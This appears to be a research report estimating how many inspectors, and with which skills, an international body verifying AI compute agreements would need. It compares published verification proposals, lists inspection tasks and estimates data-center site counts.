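# Staffing an international inspectorate for AI compute: how many people, with which skills

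## What an AI compute inspectorate would check, and why its size is uncertain

An AI compute inspectorate would check, on behalf of an international body, whether states and companies keep an agreement to limit or monitor the development of advanced artificial intelligence. None exists today. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW); and the CTBTO, which runs a worldwide sensor network under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their inspectors measure uranium, take chemical samples or read seismic records. Compute inspectors would count specialized computer chips, visit the buildings that house them and, under more demanding agreements, check what the chips calculate.

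Arms-control specialists call this kind of work verification: checking whether a party to an agreement does what it promised.

### Chips, data centers and compute thresholds

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both training and inference consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An AI chip does this faster than an ordinary processor because it performs thousands of the operations at once. Developers connect thousands of these chips with fast cables so that they work as one machine, called a cluster. A data center is the building that houses the cluster and supplies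 its electricity, cooling and network connections.

Compute means either the computing work done, which engineers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single multiplication or addition), or the capacity to do that work, which analysts usually count in chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A workload is what a group of chips is computing at a given time, whether training or inference.

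Many proposed AI agreements rely on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run, admit monitors to it or, in the strictest designs, not start it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a training run achieves 40 percent of an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days. But ten clusters of 10,000 chips, each running for 29 days, would do the same total work while each stayed at a tenth of the threshold. If developers can split a run this way, inspectors who look at one site at a time will miss it, so the inspectorate needs people who add up records across sites, firms and countries.

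The threshold is also a proxy for what governments really care about, a model's capabilities. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) defends monitoring training compute in the near term but denies that it is a permanent proxy. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a training run that complies with the threshold may still yield a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. Developers can also add capability after training by letting a model use more compute on each answer. An inspectorate would therefore need staff to revise its thresholds as well as enforce them.

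### Why inspectors would start from the chips

Inspectors cannot tell how dangerous a model is just by examining it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that many properties of the most capable models are hard to verify even for their developers. Computing power is easier to verify, and the Board gives five reasons. Frontier AI depends on it, and the compute used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical installations that outsiders can detect. Chips cannot be copied the way data and algorithms can, so a government can withhold them. Their speed, memory and connections are measurable. Few firms make or own them, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. This concentration may matter most for staffing, because inspectors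 can start counting chips at a handful of factories and follow the shipments from there.

The same brief notes that smugglers can evade such a system by diverting chips before anyone installs them in a secure site, and developers can evade it by renting data centers in countries outside the agreement. Daley raises another problem, which counting chips does not solve. One cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so an inspector who learns enough to rule out a forbidden run may also learn how fast a state can mobilize its computing power.

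Confirming that 50,000 chips are in a certain hall is a different task from confirming what they are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims about what chips are doing: that certain chips run only inference and no training, that the model on them is a specific one that has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware firm that develops verification tools, so when it says such claims can be checked, it is partly describing its own product. Its pilot runs on one rack of Nvidia chips and uses recomputation, which means repeating a sample of the declared workload on trusted machines to see whether the results match. Attestation, another common proposal, is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state.

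### Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections

Each party first submits a declaration, a formal statement of its sites, chips or workloads. The inspectorate compares it with other information, such as export records, electricity use, satellite images and other parties' declarations. Inspectors then carry out routine inspections, visiting declared sites on a schedule or at random to check that they match the declaration. Routine inspections can expose false declarations but cannot find undeclared sites, so agreements may also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites at another party's request.

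Planners can budget for routine inspections a year ahead. The inspectorate also has to keep a trained team free for a challenge inspection, even though one may never happen.

In Daley's reference case, the United States and China would agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute. Laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a technical secretariat under joint control would compare some of them with chip inventories. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a site visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. Most of the checking would therefore rely on records rather than visits.

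Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, reach a similar design from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They propose continuous remote monitoring as the main layer, on-site inspection as the second, and a right of challenge to back up both. Unusual compute readings would trigger a challenge automatically, because states have historically hesitated to accuse a violator backed by a great power. They do not discuss the false alarms an automatic trigger would produce, each of which someone would have to investigate.

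Their data also suggest that a standing international inspectorate is more likely when many states join an agreement. Parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from a two-day research sprint and a fairly small set of treaties, but the gap is wide. If Washington and Beijing made a deal between themselves, precedent suggests that American and Chinese officials would do the inspecting.

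### The political position in December 2026

No treaty limits AI development, and no international body inspects AI compute. The United States and China have begun to talk. At a first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two sides agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but in the first days of December it was still unclear whether that round had taken place. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* expected the agenda to cover risk grading, incident notification and a larger role for other countries, and did not mention inspecting compute. President Trump and President Xi also met in Shenzhen in November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement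 records this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes leading Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong who oppose a slowdown but favor safety standards and cooperation with the United States. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported that month, and concerns the companies' own internal controls and outside auditors.

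### What exists on staffing

No one appears to have published a total headcount or an operating budget for an international AI verification body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues call for a new organization modeled on the OPCW but list "how to staff it professionally" among the remaining tasks. Daley describes the duties of his joint secretariat but not its size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports one cost range, for hardware rather than staff. Expert estimates for building verification into AI chips range from tens of millions of dollars and two years, at the optimistic end, to total impossibility.

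Any total is therefore an estimate built from other numbers, and it will depend heavily on what kind of agreement the estimator has in mind. Three scenarios cover most of the range:

- In a *chip-counting agreement*, inspectors confirm only where large numbers of AI chips are.
- In a *workload-checking agreement*, they also confirm what the declared chips compute.
- In a *halt agreement*, states ban frontier training (the training of the most capable models), register small clusters and restrict some research.

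Counting chips ends once inspectors have matched the hardware against a list, but checking workloads continues for as long as the chips run and requires people who can read training code. A halt agreement would extend the checks to many small clusters and to research, which leaves few physical traces.

Even with the scenario fixed, the parties still have to choose how sure they want to be. Daley recalls that in the 1963 test-ban talks, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismology limited what either side could claim, but each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

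Such a judgment affects how many inspectors are needed. If five of 200 declared sites break the rules, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognize a violation, they would have to visit 26 sites for an even chance of catching at least one violator and 90 for a 95 percent chance. If only one site breaks the rules, those figures rise to 100 and 190. The workload varies about sevenfold with the assumed number of violators and the confidence the parties demand, even though the sites and technology stay the same.

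Technology could either reduce or increase the number of inspectors needed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that verification hardware inside the chips would depend less on auditors' capacity to oversee AI use as it grows in scale and number, though it expects sophisticated versions to take a few years. Daley is less sure that better instruments make agreement easier. States that fear espionage restrict the data they share, the missing data create doubt, and the doubt leads to demands for closer access, which revive the fear. If he is right, an inspectorate with good sensors might still face pressure to send more people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect the pace of the field to add work. The chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so someone would have to keep rewriting the inspection procedures.

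### Two ways to estimate the number

Scaling starts from the staffing ratio of an existing body, which is its staff divided by some measure of what they verify, such as sites, inspections or states. Multiplying that ratio by the corresponding number for AI gives an estimate of the staff needed. For the IAEA, the divisor could be its verification activities or the facilities it visits, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at about 3,000 a year and more than 1,300. The method's advantage is that a real organization's staff includes the lawyers, translators and payroll clerks whom planners starting from scratch tend to forget. Its weak point is the choice of divisor. A few companies own most of the computing power that matters, so a ratio per state and a ratio per site could give very different estimates, even when both come from the same body. Inspections may also not take equally long,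 because a chemical inspector asks whether a banned substance is present, while a compute inspector may have to judge whether a permitted machine is being used for something dangerous.

The other method adds up tasks. The estimator lists everything people would have to do and converts it into inspector-days, each of them one inspector working for one day on an inspection, travel included. In outline:

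headcount = D / d + r × P + H

Here D is the number of inspector-days needed a year, and d is the number of days one inspector can spend on inspections a year. P is the number of permanent posts, which are positions at sites that the inspectorate staffs continuously, and r is the number of people needed to keep one post filled through nights, weekends and leave. H is the number of headquarters staff. In an invented example, 100 sites that each receive two five-day visits a year from four inspectors require 4,000 inspector-days. At 100 inspection days per inspector, that is 40 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee over a year. Permanent posts and headquarters staff are additional. Doubling the length of each visit would double the 40 FTE, so the total depends heavily on the assumptions about individual visits.

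Adding up tasks also captures work that the existing bodies don't do, such as recomputation. It is also the better guide to the share of staff each profession should make up. The existing bodies recruit for nuclear, chemical and seismic work, so their staff lists are little help in dividing posts among machine-learning engineers, chip and data-center specialists, cryptographers and arms-control analysts.

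## What the published proposals would have people do

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements describe devices at length and staff only briefly. Yet nearly every proposed method needs people to do something, such as read serial numbers in a server rack, install a sensor or decide whether an odd-looking training run breaks the rules. These tasks make up an inspectorate's workload, and there are many more of them under an agreement that halts frontier training than under one that only requires counting chips.

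*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. Three include inspections of chip factories, and three include rerunning declared workloads. The comparison records only whether a proposal includes a method, so it doesn't show how many inspectors each design needs. The literature is also small, and much of it comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who argue for halting the development of superintelligence. They wrote four of the works discussed below, including the draft treaty behind the halt scenario.

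### Finding and counting the chips

Every scenario requires inspectors to establish where the chips are. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* laid the groundwork. Later authors cite its proposals to follow each chip from the factory to a known data center, have inspectors read activity logs that the chips keep, and repeat part of a declared training run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version of the first step that needs no new technology. International inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly so that no declared chip can be removed unnoticed. In the high-tech alternative, each chip reports its own location by answering signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its answers shows roughly how far away it is. Each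 chip would need a secret key to sign its answers, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Until chips can protect their keys, inspectors have to count the chips on site, and they have to return because operators replace broken chips and install new ones.

The fullest account of what an inspector does on arrival is by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Their inspectors would:

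- match the chips' identifiers against the declared inventory
- check that the site's total computing power is below the agreed limit
- confirm that only approved chip models are in use
- look for signs that someone has tampered with the hardware
- read the chips' activity logs
- examine the records of large training runs
- check that the operator follows the required security procedures.

Someone who knows server hardware could do the first four tasks. The others need someone who can read software records or judge a security system. The two involving logs and training records matter only if the agreement covers what the chips compute.

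Besides routine and challenge inspections, Wasil and colleagues describe continuous monitoring, in which inspectors stay at a site all the time. Arms control offers precedents for all three. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, the earlier START I treaty provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities, and the OPCW's rules allow challenge inspections. The IAEA fits nuclear containers with numbered seals that show whether a container has been opened, and its inspectors check them on each visit. Seals on server racks could shorten a recount, since inspectors would need to open only the racks whose seals had changed.

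Inspectors would also work at chip factories, where Wasil and colleagues suggest that they estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could also take sample chips partway through production to check for any required security features. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having monitors follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a declared cluster. A plant that the monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

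This work is continuous, but few sites need it. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory the chips need. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It allowed inspectors to watch the gates of designated missile plants for 13 years and weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A few dozen permanent posts at chip plants might therefore be enough to track most new chips, whereas chips already sold are spread across thousands of buildings.

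Those existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide but has located the facilities that house only about 15 percent of them. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. They judge that satellites can reliably identify data centers of about 10 megawatts or more (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) by their cooling equipment. Below that size, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. This limit rests on one open-source study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It still suggests that governments would search for hidden sites with their own satellites and informants, while analysts at the inspectorate's headquarters would compare what governments pass on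 with sales records, electricity data and declarations.

### Checking what the chips compute

For agreements that also cover workloads, Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator keep a register of everything its chips have done. Verifiers confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million of them, or 8 percent, so verifiers who could account for more than 92 percent of the cluster's time would have ruled out such a run there. But if a developer could split the run across 100 such clusters, the unexplained share at each would have to stay below 0.08 percent. The number of entries that inspectors need to check therefore depends on how well developers can divide training between sites,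 which Scher and Thiergart expect to improve.

Confirming an entry requires an analyst at headquarters to read the declaration and choose samples, technicians to recompute them, and an investigator to follow up any mismatch. Finding a site for the trusted machines is difficult because both governments would have to believe that the building leaks nothing. To avoid this problem, Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side recompute samples on computers that it alone trusts. Devices called network taps record traffic inside the data center, and the two sides compare their results after recomputing. Cankaya designed the system so that operators could add it quickly to existing data centers. The design replaces one jointly trusted laboratory with two sets of machines, each needing technicians whom its own side trusts. People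 would also have to install the taps and check that no cable bypasses them.

A simpler check needs no access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections carry enough data to answer users' questions in text but too little to train a model efficiently across groups. An inspector could verify this arrangement by examining and then monitoring the cables and network equipment, which is more like counting parts than reading software.

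*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts ways to verify compliance into six layers, each of which could in principle be enough by itself. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, network taps between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper covers only rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

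The hardware layers also create jobs. Experts from both sides would have to vet the taps, technicians would install and service the sensors, and someone would have to guard the machines that analyze the results. Much of the work in the people-based layers falls outside the inspectorate, since intelligence agencies answer to their own governments. The inspectorate would still have a whistleblower channel, which a small office at headquarters could run all year, and interviews, for which staff would travel to data centers and laboratories. Baker and colleagues consider the people-based layers the closest to ready but are unsure how well these layers work. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and an interview depends on whether the person can lie convincingly.

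The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published another proposal in 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it combines inspectors, cameras, visits to chip plants, interviews and monitoring devices. It also includes approval by an authority before training starts, which neither Baker and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart include, and it leaves out rerunning declared workloads. Approval in advance needs reviewers who can judge training plans, and a shortage of them would delay developers, whereas laboratory staff rerun workloads afterwards and can work through a backlog.

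Some proposals would check the models as well as the computations that produce them. Scher and Thiergart discuss how one government could test another's model and be sure that it was testing the right one. The testers would work in a secure computing environment that hides the model's weights from them, although current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to the developers to review code, interview key staff and check that the company carries out the model tests and safeguards it has promised. Neither group says how often this should happen. The natural time for a check would be when a new model is released, so the workload would depend on how often developers release models.

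### Inspectors as a substitute for missing hardware

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues use the same trade-off in the draft treaty. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. As engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, the inspectorate could allow more uses with fewer intrusive inspections.

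The estimates of how long this would take are rough. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could resist a competent state trying not to get caught, and say they know of no significant progress since it was published. They think engineers could fit such devices to existing chips in one to two years if the inspectorate already knows where the chips are. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one type, a secure processor attached to the chip, could be ready to fit in less than two years. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. If these estimates are right, the inspectorate would need its largest field staff in its first few years, when it has had the least time to recruit and train them.

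Inspectors can replace technical monitoring for some tasks better than for others. An inspector can check that a chip is in its rack, so the chip does not have to report its own location. But inspectors cannot see what a chip is calculating, however many of them are on site. Wasil and colleagues note that data center inspections would probably detect forbidden training only if the chips also kept activity logs. When the available methods give too little assurance, Scher and colleagues propose that the operator switch the chips off and that inspectors or approved devices continually confirm that they stay off. Guarding idle machines needs little expertise but may require someone on site around the clock.

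Staff numbers might not fall later, since sensors need servicing and the set of sites to watch may grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, an agreement that monitored clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to monitor clusters of about 1,100 after two years to keep the same coverage. Inspectors could not tell sites that small from ordinary buildings in satellite images, and there are many more of them. Better hardware would reduce the work per site, but better algorithms would add sites, and no one has estimated which effect would be larger. Scher and colleagues also cite this trend as a reason to restrict research as well as chips.

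### Checking restrictions on research

Restrictions on research would change the inspectorate's work most, because much of the research happens in places chip inspectors have no reason to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The draft treaty would monitor only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

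Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance without deciding which research should be illegal. Eight would help to find or deter secret projects, 12 apply to organizations that declare themselves capable of forbidden research, five check the use of declared chips, and three try to stop knowledge or models from spreading. He does not estimate staff for any of them. Governments would carry out several, such as intelligence gathering and sting operations. Others, including signed statements by employees that no forbidden research is under way, would cost the inspectorate little. The following would need people on its payroll throughout the year, even if software did much of the sorting:

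- *Resident auditors* would work full time inside organizations able to do forbidden research. Scher's model is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- *Reviewers of plans and papers* at headquarters would check research before it starts and again before publication. Each submission would create work, and delays would hold up legal research.
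- *Reviewers of training code* would look for unfamiliar methods in training runs on monitored chips. A new method would suggest that someone had developed it in secret.
- *Interviewers* would question researchers about their work since the ban, possibly with an official from the researcher's own country overseeing the conversation.
- *Whistleblower staff* would receive reports, protect the people who make them and pass on credible ones.
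- *Search teams* would be ready to enter buildings and examine computers under an international warrant. Scher notes that states have never used the comparable right to a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.
- *Model testers* would look for gains in ability that permitted computing and known methods do not explain.

The resident auditors could become the largest of these groups, and governments might try to do without them. Scher mentions a cheaper option, having organizations keep records and hand them over on request. He thinks organizations would accept this more easily but that it would provide weaker evidence. For organizations that have declared themselves, he expects the best method to be automated review of code and of the questions people put to AI models, with human reviewers for doubtful cases.

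The number of people to watch is as uncertain as the number of chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Interviewing 20,000 researchers once a year would mean 80 interviews every working day. He also guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on forbidden research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. That drop would leave fewer violations to find, but the researchers who stopped would keep their skills, so the list of people worth interviewing might barely shrink. If AI systems took over most of the research, interviews would be much less useful and inspectors would have to concentrate on how chips are being used.

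### The thresholds in the three scenarios

Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals set numerical thresholds. Wasil and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and the Oxford Martin report focus on methods and leave the numbers to negotiators. The first two scenarios are based on those works, so the thresholds in these scenarios are assumptions. The third scenario takes its numbers from the draft treaty.

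A *chip-counting agreement* follows Scher and Thiergart's low-tech method and Wasil and colleagues' hardware checks. It assumes that parties declare every site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors count chips at those sites, monitor chip plants and carry out challenge inspections.

A *workload-checking agreement* covers the same sites, so any difference in staff comes from the extra tasks. It adds a duty to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which two of the four proposals with thresholds would begin licensing. Cameras and counts continue, and inspectors also use the bookkeeping, taps, recomputation and interviews that Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya describe. The assumed site threshold covers less than Baker and colleagues had in mind. A cluster of 3,000 H100s would be too small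 to count as a declared site, but at 40 percent of peak speed it would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months. To close that gap, negotiators would have to lower the site threshold and pay for more inspectors.

A *halt agreement* follows the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who describe their numbers as best guesses. Its main rules are:

- States ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.
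- Developers report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with all their code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- States register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.
- States give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision.
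- States restrict research that would advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to verify.

The draft also sets up a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate the work, with divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research controls, information, technical reviews, administration and legal affairs. The United States and China would verify compliance in parallel, so some inspectors might work for either government.

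The clause on approving runs could take more staff time than many of the others. Under the draft text, inspectors representing both countries must be present at the facility and approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing. But in their commentary on the same article, Scher and colleagues describe this band as requiring "reporting but not approval". The difference would greatly affect staffing, because 10^22 FLOP is a small amount of compute. By their calculation, 16 H100s would reach it in about a week, so the smallest declared cluster could need about 50 approvals a year. A cluster of 1,000 would reach it in under three hours. If approval is required, the inspectorate would have to approve whole classes of runs at once, station people permanently at busy sites or accept long queues. The draft allows a presumption of approval for some activities, such as medical technology, which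 would reduce the load.

The inspectorate could partly control how many sites it monitors. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body require states to gather their chips into fewer facilities if there are too many sites to monitor. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. The draft also suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. Without these rules, monitoring would extend to very small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide exceed 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. The estimate covers data centers of every kind, but the draft's threshold is below 100 H100-equivalents.

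### The task list

The table below lists 18 tasks drawn from the proposals. Field work takes place at data centers, chip plants and research organizations, and headquarters work is mainly reviewing records. Laboratory work means testing equipment or models and recomputing workloads, even when the trusted machines used for this are inside a monitored data center. Sorting the tasks into these categories required judgment because the proposals rarely specify where a task would be done. Counting chips requires 8 of the tasks, checking workloads requires 13, and a halt requires all 18, but a single task, such as approving training runs, could occupy more people than several others combined.

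| Task | Kind of work | How often | Chip-counting | Workload-checking | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare declarations with sales, shipping, power and satellite data | Headquarters | At every update | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Count chips and check identifiers, seals and cameras | Field | Routine visits; continuous monitoring in a halt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor chip, memory and packaging plants | Field | Continuously | Yes | Yes | Yes |
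| Carry out challenge inspections | Field | On request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run a whistleblower channel | Headquarters | All year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test cameras, seals and other devices for tampering | Laboratory | Before use, then by sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revise thresholds and inspection procedures | Headquarters | As technology changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manage staff, budgets, translation and legal affairs | Headquarters | All year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
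| Install and service network taps and sensors | Field | Once per site, then upkeep | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check workload declarations and chip-hour accounts | Headquarters | Continuously | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recompute samples of declared workloads | Laboratory | Continuously | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interview staff at data centers and developers | Field | Periodically | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test models | Laboratory | For new models | No | Yes | Yes |
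| Approve training runs on site | Field | Every run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Confirm that switched-off chips stay off | Field | Continuously | No | No | Yes |
| Witness the transfer and destruction of chips | Field | Each event | No | No | Yes |
| Audit research organizations from inside | Field | Continuously | No | No | Yes |
| Review research plans, papers and training methods | Headquarters | Every submission | No | No | Yes |

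## Inspector-days and permanent posts

Nine of the 18 tasks take place in the field. Some need visits, which take up inspector-days, and others need permanent posts. The staff time needed for both depends first on how many places there are to inspect.

### How many sites there are

Epoch AI keeps an open database of large AI data centers, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. The latest version lists 99 sites, whose computing hardware can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equal to about 1.48 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has the equivalent of 1.02 million, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have a site with around 800,000.

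Epoch AI's list of data centers probably covers less than half of the world's working AI compute. Its *Methodology* puts the share at about 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that the researchers mainly look for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts when complete. They apply a lower threshold outside the United States and leave out most sites that opened before 2024.

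If the missing sites were as big on average as the listed ones, the world would have about 215 AI data centers. They are probably smaller, so there are probably more of them. Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate. The five largest sites together have 4.85 million H100-equivalents and 4.4 gigawatts, or about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density the 99 sites would hold about 17 million, the whole world about 37 million, and the sites missing from the list about 20 million. The number of missing sites then depends on their average size, which is an assumption:

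| Average size of an unlisted site (H100-equivalents) | Unlisted sites | All AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 174,000 (same as the listed sites) | 116 | 215 |
| 50,000 | 400 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Sales figures suggest a larger world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 20 million at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so owners added about 13 million that year. It also finds that additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth held through 2026, the stock would now be over 50 million, though some of those chips are not yet running. About 33 million of those 50 million would be at unlisted sites, and the last two rows would show about 660 and 1,650 unlisted sites instead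 of 400 and 1,000.

The threshold for declaring a site has a larger effect. A world total of 37 million H100-equivalents leaves room for at most 370 sites with 100,000 or more, or 3,700 with 10,000 or more. At the halt agreement's threshold of 16, the ceiling is over two million, too high to help a planner. The actual counts are far lower because a few sites are so large, but they would still rise steeply as the threshold fell. In November 2025, when Epoch AI published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 American sites held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share held by 86 sites at 44 percent in September 2026. The next 13 sites raised the share by only two percentage points, although growth in the world's stock hides part of their contribution.

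If the threshold were low, inspectors would also struggle to identify from outside which sites exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because operators may put smaller ones in existing buildings or city centers, where they lack a clear visual signature. Even some big buildings are hard to recognize. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. At a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the inspectorate would therefore depend on the parties' declarations for much of its list of sites.

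Negotiators would also have to define a site. Epoch counts buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart. That definition works for statistics, but inspecting one such data center may take as long as several visits if the team has to pass through security at several buildings.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Thirty-seven of the 99 listed sites are in five American states: Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa, so a team could check several on one trip. Data on other countries are poorer. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* mapped 482 clusters from another Epoch database and found 77.6 percent of their computing power in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. These shares cover only known clusters, and the similar dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) captured only 10 to 20 percent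 of existing capacity.

Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to press reporting in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Colossus 2 alone now has more. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies spread their chips over sites of that size, inspectors would have a dozen sites to visit. If the average were 20,000, they would have almost 60. China might therefore receive many more visits per chip than the United States, and its negotiators would probably object. Setting visits by computing power would avoid this but leave small sites almost unchecked.

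Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These five companies could send inventories for most of the world's AI chips in one format, which would save headquarters a great deal of work. But the owner of the chips is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Inspectors who wanted to interview the people behind a training run would have to go to the developer's offices, which Wasil and colleagues treat as a separate kind of inspection site.

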